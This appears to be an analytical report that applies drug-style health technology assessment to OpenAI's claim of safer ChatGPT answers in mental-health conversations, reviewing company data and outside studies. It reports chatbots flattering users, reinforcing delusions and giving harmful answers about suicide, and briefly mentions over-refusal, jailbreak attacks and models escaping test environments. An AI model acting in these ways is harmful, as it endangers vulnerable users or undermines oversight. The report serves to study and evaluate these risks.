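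Germany went further and made insurers pay for health apps. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory for conditions such as depression, back pain and tinnitus. An app with a completed comparative study can get a permanent place in the directory. If the study isn't finished, a safe app with promising early data can get a provisional place for a year, which the authorities may extend to two, while its maker runs the study. Insurers pay for the app during this period, at first at a price the maker sets.

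Most of the apps entered the directory provisionally. Most of those that finished the trial period have since earned a permanent place, and others left without proving a benefit. This is better than sceptics of the scheme expected. However, the makers design and pay for the studies, and they usually compare the app with ordinary care rather than with the best alternative, such as therapy from a person. Insurers also don't get their money back for an app that fails.

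Many AI products that read medical scans have been approved for sale but have no peer-reviewed evidence that they work. In a 2021 paper in *European Radiology*, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for published studies of 100 products approved for sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64. Most studies of the other 36 measured how accurately the software read images. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence of effects beyond accuracy, such as changes in doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Vendors funded or helped write about half of the papers.

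A later survey in the same journal found peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products. That is a clear improvement, although a product needed only one paper on accuracy to count. Software can find more small tumours without helping any patient live longer, if doctors would have found the dangerous ones anyway.

### Where HTA falls short

The procedure still depends heavily on the company's own evidence. NICE used to give academic groups time to build analyses of several competing drugs. After criticism from drug companies, patient organisations and politicians, it introduced a quicker process in which the academics mainly review the manufacturer's submission. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* points out that NICE made this change although manufacturers' results were known to be more optimistic than independent ones. Reviewers can correct the assumptions in a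 company's model, but they can't easily make up for a trial the company never ran.

Companies can also decline to take part in an appraisal. According to ABPI, about a fifth of NICE's appraisals are terminated. This can happen because a company expects to lose and submits nothing, so the weakest claims may never reach a committee, and NICE's high approval rate makes the industry's claims look stronger than they are. In Germany, the law treats the approval of a rare-disease drug as proof of an added benefit until sales pass a set limit. Until then, the G-BA decides only how large the benefit is.

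Outsiders don't always see the figures behind a decision. Ball and colleagues found that NICE had redacted the QALY results in 42 percent of its cancer appraisals, and Australia's agency in 50 percent. Canada's agency redacted them in only 22 percent of its appraisals of the same drugs, which suggests that much of the redaction is a choice.

Surrogate measures, which stand in for outcomes such as survival, are a persistent weakness in the evidence. Companies use them because showing that a cancer drug prolongs life can take years. *The impact of additive or substitutive clinical study design* explains that Germany accepts a surrogate only if the company has validated it under strict rules. England is more willing to consider them. In ABPI's survey, most companies that relied on a surrogate said they had submitted the highest level of evidence for it and that the committee had accepted it.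 *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK’s National Institute* describes how NICE has gradually come to accept less evidence more generally, which gets drugs to patients sooner but with less confidence that they will help.

Strict assessment also makes patients wait while committees deliberate. Companies told the ABPI that final guidance was late in 47 of 112 evaluations, by more than a year in 13. Companies caused some of these delays themselves, but they blamed NICE for most of the delays during the evaluation itself. The survey covers only about half of the appraisals completed in the period, and members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

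Politics can override the method. The UK government announced NICE's higher limit on cost per QALY in December 2025, along with a trade deal with the United States. The increase was not based on new research on what a year of health is worth to the health service. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* found no sign that committees had loosened their standards between the announcement and April 2026, when the manual changed.

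In Germany the pressure comes after the assessment, when insurers and manufacturers negotiate the price. WIdO, a research institute that belongs to a group of health insurers, complained in December 2025 that companies had found ways around the link between benefit and price, so that even drugs with no proven added benefit could sell at high prices. Insurers have an interest in saying this because they want lower prices. But the G-BA credits the assessments with saving €12 billion in 2025.

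## Applying health technology assessment to an AI company's claim

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the updated model gave answers that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies" 65 to 80 percent less often. The taxonomies are OpenAI's own written guides to good and bad answers. This claim is well suited to the procedure used to assess drugs because it contains a number, concerns people's health and comes with more published detail than most AI safety claims.

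### What OpenAI measured

The claim covers three kinds of conversation, and OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence for each.

| Signs in the conversation | Bad answers in real use, compared with the August model | Bad answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant answers in an automated test, August model to October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Down 65% | Down 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
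| Suicide or self-harm | Down 65% | Down 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Down about 80% | Down 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

The headline figure comes only from real use. It compares the model OpenAI deployed on 3 October with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August. The clinicians compared the October model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found smaller reductions.

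OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October models on 13 categories of forbidden content. Scores improved in 12 of them and fell slightly for extremism. The share of failing answers dropped by 47 percent in one self-harm test and 44 percent in another. In the announcement's automated self-harm test, the drop works out to 61 percent, so that test presumably used different conversations.

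OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change materially.

### What later versions did

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 40 days after deploying the October model. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests, though better than the August model. Early measurements from real use had "wide error bars". OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on the same tests.

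OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe answers in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%". This can't be compared with the October figure, which measured a fall in bad answers, because the size of that fall depends on the starting rate. A 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 60 to 90 percent, which would cut bad answers by three-quarters, or from 20 to 30 percent, which would cut them by only an eighth.

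The default model changed again in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new Sol model with its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of compliant answers fell from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, so the share of bad answers tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. But it saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

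OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. The card also warns readers not to compare its scores with those in earlier cards, so nobody outside the company can link these results into one series and work out how much of the October improvement remains.

### What outside tests found

The most rigorous outside study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, did not test the version of ChatGPT needed to assess the company's claim. Clinicians rated answers to 79 messages with psychotic content and 79 ordinary ones, without knowing which version had produced each answer. All three versions tested often answered the psychotic messages inappropriately, according to JAMA Network. Psychiatric News reports that the free version's answers to psychotic messages had 43 times the odds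 of a worse rating than its answers to ordinary ones.

The researchers collected these answers on 28 and 29 August 2025. Their study is good evidence that OpenAI had a problem to fix, but it did not test whether the October update fixed it.

Several later tests support the direction of OpenAI's claim. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing a troubled user. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them.

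*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model was given the conversation up to a certain point, and its next reply was scored. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 15.6 percent for the much later GPT-5.4. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

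In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues also studied long conversations. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o was among the riskiest models in their test and contrasts it with the newer GPT-5.2. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7 percent of its replies to simulated crises, the best result of four models. The other three were open-weight models, so the study did not compare GPT-5 with its closest commercial rivals.

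Other results are less favourable. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-play in which a user claimed he could walk through traffic unharmed and ChatGPT-5 praised his "god-mode energy". In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) found that the share of harmful answers to one set of suicide and self-harm prompts was 12 percent for GPT-5, 44 percent for GPT-5.1 and 29 percent for GPT-5.2. They tested the models through the API, not in ChatGPT. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which sells a competing mental-health chatbot, Ash.

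Testing a model through the API instead of the chat window can change the result. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o nearly twice as harmful through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat window. They also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed.

None of these studies compared the August and October models, so no outsider has tested the 65 to 80 percent figure itself.

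### The question and the dossier

An assessor would set the question before OpenAI submitted anything. The question might be whether ChatGPT's current default model gives fewer harmful answers than its predecessor to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment, without turning away more people who need ordinary help.

OpenAI's documents would fill part of the dossier.

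| What the assessor would require | What OpenAI published about the October update |
|---|---|
| All tests of the update, whatever they showed | Many scores, including some declines, but no statement that the list is complete |
| The rate of bad answers in real use before and after, with margins of error | Only the percentage reduction |
| Separate results for the most dangerous answers | None |
| The clinicians' instructions, their agreement, and whether they knew which model they were rating | Agreement of 71 to 77 percent |
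| Harm from excessive caution | None |
| Results for teenagers and for languages other than English | None |

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without its new safety context. In August, it published tests designed for users under 18, and in September, a measure of unnecessary refusals. But a company can't use a test of Astra to show that the October 2025 model was not too cautious.

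### The reviewer's criticisms

A reviewer would probably begin with the missing baseline. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A 65 percent reduction would have spared 78,000 of them a bad answer each week if the August model had failed 10 percent of them, but only 7,800 if it had failed 1 percent. Answers that did "not fully comply" could also range from clumsy replies to encouragement of suicide, so the total could fall by 65 percent while the worst answers stayed as common as before.

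OpenAI defined a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and then graded the model against it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that the company's mental-health evaluations still measure only whether the model violated policy. Compliance is a surrogate for what happens to the user. An answer that includes a helpline number would count as good, but Platformer points out that a person in crisis can easily ignore the number.

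Other measures OpenAI introduced also weaken the comparison in real use. For example, it moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. That would change which conversations each model received, so some of the apparent improvement could come from a different mix of users. OpenAI credits the fall in bad answers about self-harm to the new model together with "additional safeguards", so the model's own contribution is unknown.

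The automated tests have their own bias, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly. A new model with just as many faults, but in different places, would score better. DelusionEval shows how strongly this kind of selection can affect a comparison. About 64 percent of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and 86.2 percent of all the original replies showed delusion-linked behaviour. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3 percent, largely because they had picked conversations that went wrong. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by running the August model again. To remove the rest, it would need to choose conversations without regard to how any model had answered them.

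Disagreement among the clinicians may have hidden some of the improvement. Suppose each clinician independently misjudges 15 percent of answers. Two clinicians would then agree about 75 percent of the time, as OpenAI's did. If the share of bad answers truly fell from 40 to 14 percent, a drop of 65 percent, the clinicians would record a fall from 43 to about 25 percent, a drop of only 42 percent. The clinicians' lower figures therefore don't prove that the headline figure is exaggerated.

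The lack of any measure of excessive caution is harder to excuse. Stamatis and colleagues asked several chatbots 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. The GPT-5 models always answered the least risky questions directly, while Ash did so only about 5 percent of the time. A test that counts only harmful answers would reward Ash's caution, whether or not it helped the person asking.

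### A rating and a decision

GRADE needs some adaptation to rate the evidence for an AI company's claim. A test that gives both models the same conversations can start at high certainty, like a randomised trial, because the conversations can't explain a difference in the answers. A before-and-after comparison of real use starts at low certainty.

| Outcome | Certainty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bad answers to difficult test conversations | Moderate | Starts high; loses a level because OpenAI chose the cases and the marking rules |
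| 65 to 80 percent fewer bad answers in real use | Very low | Starts low; loses a level for the changing mix of conversations and the missing margins of error |
| Fewer suicides, psychotic episodes or other harms | Not rated | OpenAI published no evidence |
| No increase in harm from excessive caution | Not rated | OpenAI published no evidence about this update |

Another reviewer might lower the rating of the test results by two levels, to low. Reviewers would not normally raise a rating because of the large reduction claimed for real use while a serious risk of bias remains. In IQWiG's terms, the reviewer might find a "hint" of an added benefit of unknown size.

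A committee advising public bodies in December 2026 might then decide as follows. The decision is invented.

> The October 2025 update probably improved ChatGPT's answers to difficult test conversations. The evidence does not establish a reduction of 65 to 80 percent in ordinary use, and the figure does not apply to any current model. Schools and health services may buy ChatGPT for general work, but may not offer it as mental-health support until OpenAI submits the missing data. The committee will review this decision on 30 June 2027, or within 30 days of a change to the default model if that comes first.

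OpenAI could collect the most useful missing data at its next release by giving the new model to a random group of users while similar users kept the old one. Suppose the old model answers badly in 2 percent of relevant conversations and the new one in 0.7 percent, again a 65 percent reduction. About 1,200 relevant conversations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 0.15 percent of users have such a conversation in a given week, each group needs about 820,000 users, or 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly total. OpenAI already runs such experiments and could narrow the wide error bars by including more users.

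Outside clinicians would also need to read a random sample of conversations that OpenAI's software had not flagged. Slingshot's audit of Ash shows how to do this and why the sample has to be large. Clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000 and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had given crisis information in all six. The researchers conclude that Ash fails to give this information when needed in at most 0.5 percent of all conversations. But six relevant cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 39 percent among the people who need it.

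### What carries over

Letting the assessor set the question would be easy to copy and would have prevented the confusing switch between the August model and GPT-4o. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) makes a related proposal for AI used in healthcare, suggesting that developers define the intended outcomes, preferably in public, before they build the system. The framework borrows medicine's stages, from an early check that the system suits the problem to monitoring after release.

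Registration needs more care because a company runs many tests while training a model, and registering every one would make the important ones hard to find. Medicine separates exploratory work from trials meant to confirm a result, and an AI company could do the same by registering only the tests it intends to cite in public. It could still add tests later if it labelled them as new. OpenAI did this in October, noting that the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests had not existed when the August model launched.

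A duty to submit all results might be easier to enforce for AI companies than for drug companies, because each test uses the company's computers and usually leaves a log. An inspector with inside access could compare the logs with the dossier.

Independent reviewers could also repeat an AI company's tests, which may take only days, whereas NICE's academics can rework a drug company's model but can't repeat its trial. Kirgis and colleagues showed that the API is a poor substitute for the chat window and can change within two months, so the reviewers would need a preserved copy of the complete product.

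A shared test would make the results easier to compare. One candidate is VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checked it against the judgements of licensed clinicians. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.77 among the clinicians and an alignment of 0.81 between their consensus and the automated judge. The clinicians had mixed views on whether the simulated users were realistic, so the test would be more convincing if it were used alongside real conversations.

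Publishing the committee's reasons would work for AI as it does for drugs. Reassessment would matter more than it does for drugs, but the committee would have to specify in advance which changes require it. A new default model should require reassessment, and so should a change to the filters or to the rules for choosing which model answers. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices obtain approval for a described set of future changes, and an AI company could file a similar plan.

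### What does not carry over easily

Drug trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. For a chatbot, the previous version can usually serve as the comparison group if the company releases the new one gradually. This works for counting bad answers, but deaths are too rare to measure this way. Suppose 10 in 100,000 at-risk users come to serious harm in a month and a safeguard prevents a fifth of those cases. Detecting that reduction would take about 3.5 million at-risk users in each group, and someone would have to link their conversations to their medical records.

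Health records alone are a weak substitute. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched one large American health system and found that 0.013 percent of patients with a psychosis diagnosis had records of psychosis worsened by AI use. Many of the cases followed the release of GPT-4o, but the study could not show that the model caused them. The paper calls this figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of diagnosed patients is not comparable to a share of messages, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

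Unlike a disease, people who want to misuse a model can learn from published results. One answer is to test with attackers whose methods weren't used in training. OpenAI did this for Astra, taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model it had kept out of training. This is better than reusing familiar attacks, but people outside the company may still devise others, so any rating of a safeguard against misuse should expire quickly. Antibiotics are a partial parallel in medicine, because health authorities keep monitoring them as bacteria become resistant.

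People in distress may resist a safeguard, though most are not trying to defeat it. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), simulated teenagers who pushed back against a chatbot's limits got more unsafe answers about diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 percent of cases.

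A more basic problem is that AI models are replaced quickly. Germany allows six months to assess a new drug, and the October model had several successors within that time. Flu vaccine strains change each year, and regulators generally accept laboratory evidence linking the new vaccine to the old one instead of a new trial of whether it prevents flu. An AI company could likewise run the old and new models on one fixed set of conversations. Before that set became too easy, the company would need to introduce a new set and use both for a while.

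No such test can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A committee could examine warning signs, such as models escaping from test environments, but it would need reasons to think that fewer warning signs mean a lower chance of disaster. It could also appraise the company's written argument, as METR does. In either case, the committee would rate the certainty very low under GRADE, and it would have to decide which precautions to demand without a reliable estimate of the risk.

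Reviewers can read dangerous details in confidence and publish their conclusions, much as NICE does with trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects the material, but the auditor has to trust whoever controls the system that wrote it. For mental-health claims, the obstacle is more often privacy. Moore and colleagues released de-identified conversations of about 20 messages but withheld longer ones because they could not reliably remove everything that might identify someone.

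### What could replace control over payment

Health technology assessment bodies get evidence because a company that withholds it may lose a sale to a whole health system. No such body pays for most people's use of ChatGPT, so assessors would need another way to make OpenAI provide evidence.

Public procurement comes closest to HTA. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with especially strong rules for health and defence. A school system could already ask for a dossier without a new law. But its contract would cover only the version it buys, and many of its pupils use the free version at home, which did worse than GPT-5 in the JAMA Psychiatry study. If a buyer's business were valuable enough to the company, it could require evidence on every version offered to the public.

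Insurers could charge more for a product with poor evidence, or refuse to cover it. But they have little data on past losses to help them set prices, and some may exclude AI from their policies, which would leave them no reason to ask for evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments settle the insurers' outstanding requests for exclusions and require AI suppliers to carry explicit cover. Even then, insurers could not cover the losses from a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them.

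The power to forbid a sale is much stronger. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed oversight of the most capable models based on the American system for approving drugs and devices. Developers would have to show that their models were safe before passing set points. But a ban is all-or-nothing, which makes it poorly suited to settling whether a safeguard reduced harm by 65 percent or 30 percent, and a regulator may hesitate to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people over that difference.

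A milder rule would let the company sell the product but not advertise a safety result without publishing a dossier. The FTC's order against Workado already works this way for one company. If applied widely, the rule might lead companies to make fewer claims and publish less, so it would need to be combined with a basic duty to report.

Liability applies after someone has been hurt. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. Such lawsuits can force a company to produce records that no auditor has seen, but they take years and depend on a family connecting a death to particular conversations. They can also discourage research, since an internal study that finds harm may be used as evidence against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided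 auditors follow established good practice. Without that condition, a company could use a friendly audit to escape responsibility.

### The arguments over a heavier regime

The case for a heavier regime is that many people are affected and the alternatives are weak. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million people a week discuss planning or intending suicide with ChatGPT. These users can't judge the evidence behind its safeguards, and the outside researchers who tried used the wrong version, the wrong interface or a few dozen simulated conversations. A dossier would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little.

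A small developer might not be able to afford a dossier. If one costs $2 million, it takes 0.02 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $10 million. Developers of open-weight models also can't see how people use a model after downloading it or force anyone to install a safer version. A fair regime would base its requirements on the number of users and the severity of the possible harm, and would require whoever runs the service to provide evidence of real use. There would still be no service operator to provide that evidence when an individual runs a model at home.

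Delay could also lead to deaths. If the October update kept 78,000 people a week from getting a bad answer, about two million more users would have received one during a six-month assessment before release. This is a good reason to let companies release safety improvements at once and assess their claims afterwards. It is a weaker reason to let them release a more capable model without prior review, because that model may also bring new dangers.

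Even supporters of outside review worry about false reassurance, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. In the comparison by Stamatis and colleagues, all seven chatbots scored close to 100 percent on two of the four tests. A regulator who relied on those two would have approved every product, including those that gave harmful answers to between 12 and 44 percent of the suicide and self-harm prompts in another test. Official approval might then lead people in crisis to trust a chatbot more than they do now. A committee can lower that risk by publishing what it did not examine as prominently as its verdict, and by withdrawing the verdict when the product changes. Users may still go on trusting a product after its approval has lapsed.
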